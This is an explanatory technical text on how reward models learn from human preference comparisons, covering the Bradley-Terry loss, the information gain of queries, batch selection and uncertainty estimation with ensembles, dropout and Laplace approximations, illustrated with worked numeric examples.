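# Judging how much a piece of human feedback teaches a reward model

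## What informative feedback is and how a reward model learns from it

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's reply. A higher score means a stronger prediction that people would prefer that behaviour. Developers then train a second system, the robot's controller or the chatbot itself, to behave in ways that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant.

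Reward models learn from human feedback because nobody can write the scoring function down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express that goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour that satisfies it without doing what the person wants. Demonstrations don't help when a robot has many joints and a non-human shape, but people can still recognise good behaviour. In the experiments, contractors compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Lambert points out that with text, too, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.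 The preferred answer is sometimes still wrong, because it only has to be better than the other one.

An annotator is the person who gives feedback, and a query is what they judge, usually a pair of responses or clips. Lambert puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so it matters how much each answer teaches the reward model.

### How one comparison changes the model

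Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the assumption behind this formula as a local approximation to a complicated process, not as a claim that human values really lie on one scale.

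Training compares the prediction with the annotator's actual choice by means of the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is near zero when the model already favoured the chosen response by a wide margin, and it grows steadily as the model favours the other response more. Each training step changes the model's parameters to lower the loss. An annotator's answer pushes the two scores apart with a strength given by the derivative of the loss, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on a preference dataset, lists the loss at score gaps of 1 and 3 in either direction. The other figures below follow from the formulas.

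| Gap in favour of the chosen response | Probability the model gave to that choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a real comparison as its running example. A user asked who the South African president was. One chatbot answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred this reply. In the simplest kind of reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. Suppose such a model had given both replies the same score, so that the push is 0.5. The update then raises each weight in proportion to 0.5 times the difference between the two replies on that feature. The preferred reply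 was longer, more cautious and more up to date, so the weights on length, caution and accuracy all go up. A single label cannot show which of these the annotator cared about, so finding out requires more comparisons that vary them separately.

Large reward models work the same way, except that the features come from a language model and training adjusts them too. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters and trains on 256 comparisons per step, so one comparison is a small part of each update.

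### What remains unknown

A trained network gives every response a definite score, even when it has learned from very little feedback. Measuring how much an answer taught also requires a record of what is still uncertain. The Bayesian approach keeps this record by assigning a probability to each of a set of candidate reward functions. The probabilities after the feedback so far are called the posterior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states the rule for updating them: multiply each candidate's previous probability by the probability it gave to the answer received, then rescale so that the total is 1. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), for instance, the learner starts with equal probabilities and applies this rule after every comparison.

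Entropy condenses the posterior into one number, measured in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the candidates.

Two equally probable candidates give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and certainty gives 0.

Suppose two candidates, one that rewards brevity and one that rewards thoroughness, each have probability 0.5. The brevity candidate scores a short reply 3 points higher than a long one, and the thoroughness candidate does the reverse. If an annotator who sees both replies picks the short one, the probability of the brevity candidate rises to 0.953, and entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.28.

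Suppose the learner starts over with a query that compares a sensible reply with gibberish of the same length. Both candidates score the sensible reply 3 points higher, and the annotator picks it. The label is correct, but both candidates gave it the same probability, so the posterior does not change and the learner gains zero bits of information. Methods such as the one in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) try to avoid uninformative queries by choosing the query with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

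Not all uncertainty will yield to more answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate two kinds with a pair of examples:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself: whether a fair coin will land heads or tails.
- Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that information could cure: whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, for someone who has no dictionary to hand.

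A reward model can return 50% because people are evenly split or because it has too little relevant training data. If two poems divide readers evenly, a thousand more labels will only confirm the split. But a few labels could teach the model which of two answers about tax law people prefer, if it has never trained on tax questions. The push in the table is 0.5 in both cases, so the size of an update is a poor guide to how much there was to learn.

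### Informativeness and four ways to assess it

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and derives seven qualities of good feedback from them. One is informativeness, defined as "the amount of information the feedback provides about how to update the model". Informative feedback is new and relevant.

On this definition informativeness does not belong to the answer alone. It depends on the state of the reward model at the time, and an answer that taught a lot at the beginning of training may teach nothing a week later. Metz and colleagues add that informativeness may be hard to judge when a human gives the feedback. That is easy to believe, since the annotator normally sees two responses and nothing of the model's internal state. They list four ways to assess it from the model's side:

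- Information gain: how much the feedback tells about the reward model's parameters, which one can calculate directly in some problems.
- Epistemic uncertainty: how unsure the reward model is about the items in the query, often estimated from the disagreement among several models with the same training data (an ensemble), or how far that uncertainty drops after the update.
- Learning impact: how far the parameters move, and how quickly performance rises as feedback accumulates.
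- Coverage: which part of the state-action space the feedback reaches.

The four readings of learning impact can conflict. For example, a mistaken label may shift the reward model's parameters a lot, so its impact is large when measured by update strength but harmful when measured by the learning curve.

Coverage is the only one of the four that needs no reward model to compute. The state-action space is every situation paired with every action the system could take in it. For a chatbot, that means all prompts with all possible replies. Ten thousand comparisons of news summaries cover a small corner of this space and include no computer code. Coverage also matters within a topic. For a weighted-sum reward model, Liu and colleagues show that the information in a comparison grows with the contrast between the two responses' features, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability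 that one response is preferred over the other. That factor is 0.25 when either response is equally likely to be preferred and 0.045 when one response's predicted reward is 3 higher. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the contrast in politeness is zero, so the model can't learn how much weight to give politeness, however many labels it gets.

An example in Young (2026), *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows how much a gap in coverage can limit learning. Labels in one region are coin flips, whatever the truth about a second region, where a single label reveals that truth exactly. A learner that samples only the coin-flip region keeps one full bit of uncertainty about the second region, however many labels it collects. If one label in ten thousand comes from the second region, the learner still has on average about nine tenths of the bit after a thousand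 labels. Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Young concludes that this definition is incomplete until one says where the data will come from. This matters in practice for reward models, because whoever selects the queries decides where the data comes from.

A dataset can cover every topic and still teach the reward model little, because one response in each pair may be so clearly better that the model already predicts which one people will prefer. Metz and colleagues note that whether information is redundant depends on the state of the reward model.

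### Correct, consistent and harmful answers

Precision and unbiasedness, two other qualities in the same framework, are easy to confuse with informativeness. A precise annotator gives consistent answers to the same or similar queries. An unbiased annotator makes no systematic errors, such as favoring long or expert-sounding replies. An annotator who always picks the longer reply is precise but biased, and the reward model will learn a lot from them, though most of it will be wrong. One who gives the right answer to the same easy pair fifty times is precise and unbiased but soon teaches the model nothing new. A hesitant annotator working on an unfamiliar topic may be the most useful of the three.

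Each quality also requires different evidence. Repeating a query tests precision. Testing for bias requires a reference set with trusted labels, which is often unavailable. Measuring informativeness requires access to the reward model.

The table of pushes shows why we can't judge any of this from the size of an update. An answer that contradicts the model by 3 points pushes about twenty times as hard as one that agrees with it by 3 points. That push corrects the model if the model was wrong, but makes it less accurate if the annotator misclicked. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, derive the same pattern for a related method that trains the language model directly on comparisons. The weight on a pair approaches zero as the model's agreement with the label grows, and approaches its maximum as the contradiction grows. They recommend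 training on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and a tenth of the data chosen this way beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of their tests. This is good evidence that preference datasets contain a lot of redundancy, but weaker evidence about human error, since three of their four datasets were synthetic.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, looked for harmful labels in human data. They trained a small reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of summaries and estimated how each label affected the model's error on other comparisons. Removing the 10% of labels that looked most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Removing the most helpful 30%, as ranked by a simpler estimate, cut accuracy to chance. They speculate that helpful labels give new information in areas where the model has learned little,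 while harmful labels strongly contradict the consensus of the rest of the data.

Christiano and colleagues reduced the effect of mistaken answers by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the push from an answer that contradicts the model by 3 points drops from 0.95 to 0.44, and at 6 points it is only 0.04, because training treats a very surprising answer as a probable slip. This equally weakens the push from a careful annotator who corrects a confidently wrong model.

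### The order of the task

Judging feedback therefore takes several steps, before and after a query is answered. Before asking, one can score the query by how much its possible answers would teach the model on average. This is the only point at which a wasteful question can be dropped before anyone spends time answering it. Once the answer is in, one can compare the model before and after the update to measure how much it changed, which may be more or less than predicted.

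A change in the reward model may not be an improvement, so the next step is to test its performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends measuring its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, the calibration of its predicted probabilities, and the behaviour of the system it is then used to train. Raw scores are unsuitable for this test because they have no absolute meaning.

The forecast and the before-and-after comparison both assume some link between the reward and the annotator's answers. That link may be wrong if the annotator is unreliable or attended to only part of what was on the screen. In the example of the short and the long reply, one answer was calculated to remove 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If the annotator had picked at random, the posterior would have moved just as far and the result would still have been 0.72 bits, even though the answer contained no information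 about what anyone prefers.

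## Computing the information gain of a query

A query's expected information gain is the average reduction in posterior entropy, calculated before anyone answers the query. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, drew on Claude Shannon's work to measure how much an experimenter learns about an unknown quantity from an experiment, given their prior beliefs. Lindley intended the measure for experiments that aim to increase knowledge rather than to settle a decision. Statisticians still use it to develop prior distributions and design experiments, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) explain in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*. For a reward model, the unknown quantity is the reward function, and the experiment is showing a query to an annotator.

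In 1992, David MacKay applied the same thinking to choosing training data. His paper, *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derives three criteria, which differ in what the information gained is about. All three assume that the set of hypotheses is correct, and MacKay warned that this might be their main weakness. Reward models have the same problem, because if no candidate reward function depends on tone, the calculated gain from a query about tone is zero, however much annotators care about it.

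### Two ways to write the same quantity

The direct calculation follows the definition. Work out the posterior that each possible answer would produce, average the entropies of those posteriors, and subtract the result from the current entropy:

gain = H(w) − Σ P(a) · H(w | a), summed over the possible answers a.

Here w is the reward function, or the parameters that determine it. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons why the information gain is hard to compute. The entropy of a posterior over many parameters usually cannot be calculated exactly. Each possible answer to each candidate query also needs its own posterior update, so choosing one query from a pool of 500,000 pairs would take a million updates.

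They get around both problems with a rearrangement. The gain is the mutual information between the answer and the reward function, meaning the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can just as well calculate how much knowing the reward function would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write out the derivation, which comes down to three steps:

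1. Entropy is the average of −log₂ of a probability. The gain is therefore the average of log₂ [P(w | a) / P(w)] over reward functions and answers.
2. By Bayes' rule, P(w | a) / P(w) equals P(a | w) / P(a).
3. Substituting this gives the average of log₂ [P(a | w) / P(a)], which is H(a) minus the average of H(a | w).

For a query with two answers, A and B, the formula becomes

gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

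Each candidate reward function gives answer A some probability p, and p̄ is the posterior-weighted average of these predictions. The expected information gain is the entropy of the average prediction, h(p̄), minus the average entropy of the candidates' predictions, h(p). h(p̄) measures the total uncertainty about the answer, and subtracting the average of h(p) removes the aleatoric part and leaves the epistemic part.

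The calculation now involves only the probabilities of two answers, and the same posterior can be used for the whole pool. Houlsby and colleagues named the method BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, because the gain is high when each candidate assigns a high probability to one answer but the candidates differ on which answer. The same paper extends the method to pairwise preferences. Bıyık and colleagues later used the formula to choose questions about how a robot should behave.

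The expected gain from a query with two possible answers is at most 1 bit. It is also never negative, because mutual information is never negative. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) distinguishes this expected gain from the effect of one actual answer, which can increase entropy.

### Four reward functions and three queries

Suppose four reward functions for a chatbot are equally probable, so the posterior entropy is 2 bits. A developer can choose between three queries:

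- The length query compares a short reply with a long one. Two candidates favour the short reply and two favour the long one.
- The poem query compares two poems to which all four candidates give the same score.
- The warning query compares a reply that contains a safety warning with one that doesn't. Three candidates favour the warning.

| Query | Predictions of the four candidates | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Expected gain |
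|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Poem | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| Warning | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 bits |

The answers to the length query and the poem query are equally hard to predict. On the length query, every candidate assigns 90% probability to one answer, but not all to the same one, so the annotator's choice shows which two candidates are probably wrong. On the poem query, every candidate assigns 50% probability to each answer, so neither answer changes the posterior.

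The warning query gives an easy check of the rearranged formula against the definition. With probability 0.7, the annotator prefers the reply with the warning. The probabilities of the three candidates that predicted this then rise from 0.25 to 0.32 each, the fourth candidate's falls to 0.04, and the entropy drops by 0.25 bits, from 2 to 1.75. With probability 0.3, the annotator prefers the reply without the warning. The fourth candidate's probability then rises to 0.75, the others fall to 0.08 each, and the entropy drops by 0.79 bits. Weighting the two drops by their probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.41 bits, as in the table.

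The reward model would learn about three times as much from the surprising answer as from the expected one. But the surprising answer is less likely, so the length query, which yields 0.53 bits whichever way the annotator answers, is the better choice.

### Estimating the gain for a large model

A neural reward model has far too many possible parameter settings to list, so in practice one works with a sample of them. If M is the number of reward functions in the sample, the estimate that Bıyık and colleagues use is

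gain ≈ (1/M) Σ P(a | w) · log₂ [M · P(a | w) / Σ P(a | w′)],

where the outer sum runs over both answers and all M reward functions, and the inner sum runs over the M reward functions again. This is the rearranged formula with the sample in place of the full posterior. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use the same estimate for neural networks. The procedure goes like this:

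1. Draw M reward functions from the posterior. For a neural network these are approximate samples, such as the members of an ensemble.
2. Assemble a pool of candidate pairs.
3. For each pair, use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the probability that each sampled reward function gives to answer A.
4. Take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy.
5. Show the highest-scoring pair to the annotator, update the posterior with the answer, and start again.

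Zhou and Biyik note that any two clips in a dataset can form a query, so 1,000 clips already make 499,500 pairs. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random queries for their simulations and searched among those. A reward model scores each clip separately, so ten sampled reward functions need only 10,000 reward calculations for 1,000 clips. Every prediction about a pair then follows from subtracting one clip's reward from the other's.

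Drawing the samples takes more computation. An ensemble of ten requires training ten models and retraining them as labels arrive. Zhou and Biyik avoid this by tracking uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters, from which they can draw as many samples as they like.

Using fewer samples saves computation but biases the estimate downwards. A single sample always gives 0 bits, because the estimate measures how much the predictions of the sampled reward functions differ. For the length query, two samples drawn at random with replacement from the four candidates make the same prediction half the time, which gives an estimate of 0. Otherwise the estimate is 0.53, so the average is 0.27, half the true value. Ten samples give 0.48 on average. The estimate becomes exact only as M goes to infinity.

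A bias that was the same for every query wouldn't matter, because the developer chooses a query by its rank. But with few samples, the ranking also depends on which candidates happen to be drawn. Suppose the two samples are the dissenting candidate from the warning query and the one candidate that favours both the long reply and the warning. They agree about length, so the length query scores 0, and they disagree about the warning, so the warning query scores 0.53. The developer then asks the warning query, which is the worse question.

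Step 5 is also greedy, meaning it picks the best next query without planning later ones. Bıyık and colleagues presented a proof that a greedy sequence is nearly as informative as the best possible one. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, including Bıyık, later wrote more cautiously in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that no such guarantee is known for this method when each query depends on earlier answers. They also object that information about parameters that don't affect behaviour is wasted.

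A score in bits helps with deciding when to stop asking queries. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's expected gain for things like the time it takes to answer, and stop when the result is negative for every query. Someone still has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of an annotator's time.

### Why unpredictable answers can be uninformative

The entropy of the average prediction, called the total predictive entropy, measures how unpredictable the answer to a query is, but not how much the answer would teach the reward model. It is 1 bit for both the length query and the poem query, even though only one of them is useful. A developer who always asks the question with the least predictable answer may therefore spend the budget on questions whose answers are random.

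According to Houlsby and colleagues, statisticians proposed the shortcut for problems in which every measurement is equally noisy. The average entropy is then the same for all queries, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking, but it does when noise varies from one query to another. Choosing by total entropy did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes. It did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

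Preference data contain a lot of noise. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. To see roughly how this limits information gain, suppose each annotator independently picks the better response with some fixed probability. Agreement of 75% then implies a probability of 0.85, and even a query that splits the candidates perfectly has an expected gain of at most about 0.4 bits. At 60% agreement, the limit is 0.15 bits. Most of the entropy in such answers is noise, which total entropy does not subtract.

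Counting votes has a similar flaw. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe a disagreement score f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of sampled reward functions that favour one option. The score is highest when the vote is evenly split, but it ignores how confident each vote is. If two reward functions give an option a 0.51 probability of being preferred and two give it 0.49, the score is at its maximum, yet the expected gain is 0.0003 bits. The flaw may not be serious in practice, because in the paper's experiments ensemble disagreement was better than information gain for choosing queries.

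*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from an intuition that seems to contradict all this. Pairs with nearly equal rewards are the most ambiguous, the argument goes, and so they are the informative ones to ask about. That sounds like a recommendation of the poem query. The two views are easier to reconcile when the candidates' predictions differ only slightly, because the expected gain is then approximately

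p̄(1 − p̄) · V / (2 ln 2) bits,

where V is the posterior variance of the reward gap, a measure of how much the candidates differ about the size of the gap. A near tie makes p̄(1 − p̄) as large as possible. But if all the candidates agree that the pair is tied, V is zero and so is the gain. Near ties are worth asking about when the tie itself is in doubt.

Liu and colleagues list V, used on its own, as one of the common scores for choosing comparisons. It has the opposite problem, because candidates can give gaps of very different sizes and still predict the same answer. If two equally probable candidates put a response ahead by 3 points and by 9 points, V is 9, but both predict with near certainty that the response will win, so the expected gain is only 0.02 bits. If they instead put it 1 point ahead and 1 point behind, V is only 1, but the expected gain is 0.16 bits.

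### Questions that people cannot answer

Volume removal, a popular method in robotics, measures how much probability an answer removes from the candidates before Bayes' rule rescales the total to 1. A candidate that assigned the answer a probability of 0.9 loses a tenth of its weight. On the poem query, either answer cuts all four candidates from 0.25 to 0.125, so the method counts half the volume as removed. Rescaling then returns every candidate to 0.25.

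For queries with two answers, the expected volume removed is 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction. Because it depends only on p̄, it ranks queries exactly as total entropy does and likewise fails to separate uncertainty about the reward model from noise in the human's answer.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with two identical options gets the highest possible volume removal score. Such a query teaches nothing, so its expected information gain is zero. They think volume removal works in practice because the search for the highest-scoring query often gets stuck at another query that happens to be more useful.

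Even when the options differ, people may not be able to tell them apart. In one example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is initially equally probable. Volume removal splits the range in half, so the person has to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This would be an excellent question if people could feel the difference. Because they can't, each candidate reward function predicts something close to a coin flip, the average entropy is high, and the information gain formula gives the query a low score. A query with two speeds further apart scores higher.

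So the formula favours questions that are easy to answer, even though it has no separate term for easiness. To test whether people notice, Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a physical robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

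These results compare information gain with a method known to ask hard questions. Questions chosen by information gain were only slightly easier than random ones, judging by how often simulated users answered wrongly. The method also relies on an assumed model of human choice to predict what people will find easy, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that model.

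### Choosing several queries at once

Updating a large reward model after every answer is impractical, so developers usually send annotators queries in batches. The simplest way to fill a batch is to score each query separately and take the highest-scoring ones. But a high-scoring query often has near-duplicates in the pool, which score high for the same reason.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example wants two queries, and the pool contains a second length query with a different pair of replies but the same four predictions. The joint gain in the table is the mutual information between the two answers, taken together, and the reward function.

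| Batch | Sum of the separate gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both length queries | 1.06 bits | 0.74 bits |
| One length query and the warning query | 0.94 bits | 0.85 bits |

If we score each query separately, we select both length queries, since each scores 0.53 and the warning query scores only 0.41. But after one length query has been answered, the other adds just 0.21 bits, mostly by guarding against a mistake in the first answer. The warning query would add 0.32 bits, because it separates two candidates that the length query does not distinguish.

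Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, tested this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They included each image three times with a little noise added, and selected images for labelling in batches of ten. Scoring the images separately did worse than picking them at random. Their alternative, BatchBALD, scores the batch as a whole by taking the entropy of all the answers together and subtracting the average entropy of each one. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that the difference between the summed scores and the joint score equals the total correlation of the answers, which measures how much they overlap. For the two length queries, this difference is 0.32 bits.

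The computation needed for joint entropy grows quickly with the number of queries, because ten queries with two answers each have 1,024 possible combinations of answers and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Finding the best batch would also mean comparing every possible set of queries. Kirsch and colleagues instead build the batch one query at a time, always adding the one that raises the joint gain the most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable joint gain, provided the joint gain is calculated correctly. In their experiments, they calculated it exactly for roughly the first four items in a batch and estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations after that. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* reduces the computation by accounting for overlap only between pairs of queries.

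Joint scoring doesn't always prevent duplicates. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives a simple two-class example in which BatchBALD still picks points close together. The paper attributes this to label noise, which adds enough uncertainty near the chosen point to weaken the penalty for overlap. Its own method penalises similar points directly.

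Near-duplicates are common in preference data because one prompt often appears with many pairs of responses. Melo and colleagues used a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries whose training split had about 93,000 comparisons but only around 14,000 distinct prompts. When they filled batches by scoring each comparison separately with BALD, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. BALD needed as many labels as random selection on this dataset.

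Their remedy adds a second term to the score, which measures how widely the selected prompts spread out in the language model's internal representation of text. After choosing each prompt, the method lowers this term for similar prompts. The uncertainty scores stay fixed until the batch is complete, which avoids the computation that joint entropy requires. Almost all the batches then contained only distinct prompts. To reach the same performance as with random selection, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on a separate set of news summaries.

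Redundancy is therefore a plausible reason BALD failed on the Reddit data, although Melo and colleagues also suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poor. The second term depends on the language model placing similar prompts close together. If nonsensical prompts are scattered across the representation, the method may select them just because nothing else is nearby.

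## Estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model

Calculating expected information gain requires a set of reward functions that are plausible given the feedback so far. In the example with four reward functions, the developer had the full list and the probability of each. A neural reward model is a single network with one setting of its parameters, so developers have to construct the other plausible settings themselves. The accuracy of the calculated gain depends on how well they do this.

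### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

In principle, Bayes' rule also works for a neural network, if each setting of the parameters is treated as a candidate reward function. But making the probabilities total 1 requires a sum over all the candidates, and even a small network has too many to sum over. The network in most of Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments has only two hidden layers of 64 units, yet it has more than 4,000 parameters. Trying just two values for each would mean over 10¹²⁰⁰ combinations.

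One shortcut is to assume the posterior is Gaussian, or bell-shaped. It can then be described by a mean and a covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, or about four million terabytes. The assumption may also be wrong, because very different parameter settings can fit the same labels equally well. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the assumption by exploring the posterior in a long random walk, but it is slow. Zhou and Biyik applied it to only the last layer of their small networks, and a run still took about 13 hours, compared with 12 minutes for their own method.

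### Training several reward models

The most common substitute is an ensemble. If K reward models give response A the rewards r₁(A) to r_K(A), their mean and standard deviation are

r̄(A) = (1/K) Σ r_k(A)

u(A) = √[ Σ (r_k(A) − r̄(A))² / (K − 1) ].

In an ensemble of reward models, the mean of the members' predictions serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of one pretrained language model on identical comparisons. Only the random seed differed, but this changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data, which is enough to make the members disagree. Training pulls them towards the same prediction where labels are plentiful, but where there are none, each member's prediction depends on its starting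 values.

Some developers also train each ensemble member on different data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had each member ignore a random half of the comparisons and count the rest double. This improved the uncertainty estimates slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data, because members trained on less were less accurate.

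Training five large models takes a lot of compute, so developers often have the models share most of their network. A frozen language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Several small networks, called heads, then each turn the embedding into a reward. The language model runs only once per response, however many heads there are. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the heads on a two-billion-parameter model had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, but they still disagreed on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The paper interprets this disagreement as meaningful variation in what the heads learned. It would also need to show that the heads disagree more where they are wrong.

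Heads can become too similar. If each head is just a weighted sum of the embedding, the loss usually has a single minimum once there are enough labels, so fully trained heads would all reach it and show no uncertainty. A common remedy is to penalise each head for moving away from its random starting point. Strong evidence from the labels outweighs the penalty, but the heads stay different where the evidence is weak.

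Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise between separate models and separate heads. Each ensemble member keeps the language model's weight matrices fixed and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to each one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the number in the original. Members can then differ in every layer but take much less storage than separate models.

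### Centring the rewards

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so training never determines their overall level. An ensemble can therefore look uncertain even when its members agree about which replies are better. Suppose one member gives a short reply 5 points and a long one 4, and another member gives them −1 and −2. Both members give the short reply a 73% chance of being preferred, so their losses are identical, but the standard deviation of each reply's reward across the two members is 4.2.

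Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the constant can even differ from one prompt to the next. A developer who cautiously takes the lowest reward in the ensemble may then just be picking the member with the lowest level. They fix this by adding a small penalty to the loss:

η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))².

The penalty pulls the two rewards towards opposite values. In the example, both members would move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

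Centring matters most when a developer scores single responses, for instance to penalise a chatbot for replies with uncertain rewards. Choosing a query requires only each ensemble member's probability that answer A is preferred, and the constant that centring removes cancels out of that probability.

### Getting many reward functions from one network

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so when the network makes predictions. Twenty passes with different parts switched off give twenty rewards, and the formulas for the mean and standard deviation apply as before. Only one network needs training. But the developer sets the fraction of the network to switch off, and that fraction does not fall as labels accumulate, so the spread may reflect the setting as much as any lack of data. When Zhou and Biyik varied the number of samples,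 dropout models had average log-likelihoods between −0.61 and −0.82 on held-out comparisons. Predicting 50% every time would give −0.69. Ensembles did better, at −0.31 to −0.54. Log-likelihood depends on both how well the models fit and how good their uncertainty estimates are.

A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. If a small change to a weight would make the model fit the labels much worse, the labels determine that weight well. If the loss hardly changes, many other values are plausible. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, explain why this is impractical for a whole language model. The matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian, grows with the square of the number of parameters, and computing it takes a full pass over a dataset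 that keeps growing. They apply the method only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters:

1. Train the reward model in the usual way, with a penalty on large weights.
2. Treat the language model as fixed, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding z.
3. Compute the Hessian for the last layer, H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, d is the difference between the two embeddings in a comparison, and p is the predicted probability of the chosen response.
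4. Use a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance H⁻¹, as the posterior. The uncertainty of a response's reward is then u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose the embedding has two features, length and politeness, and λ is 1. A hundred comparisons differ by one unit in length and not at all in politeness, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The entry for length in H is 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, so the standard deviation of that weight is 1/√26, or about 0.2. The weight on politeness keeps its original standard deviation of 1. Each new comparison adds one term to H, so updating the estimate takes little compute. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p) to avoid recomputing the earlier terms as the weights change. Without that factor, a comparison the model could already predict reduces uncertainty as much as one it gave a probability near 0.5.

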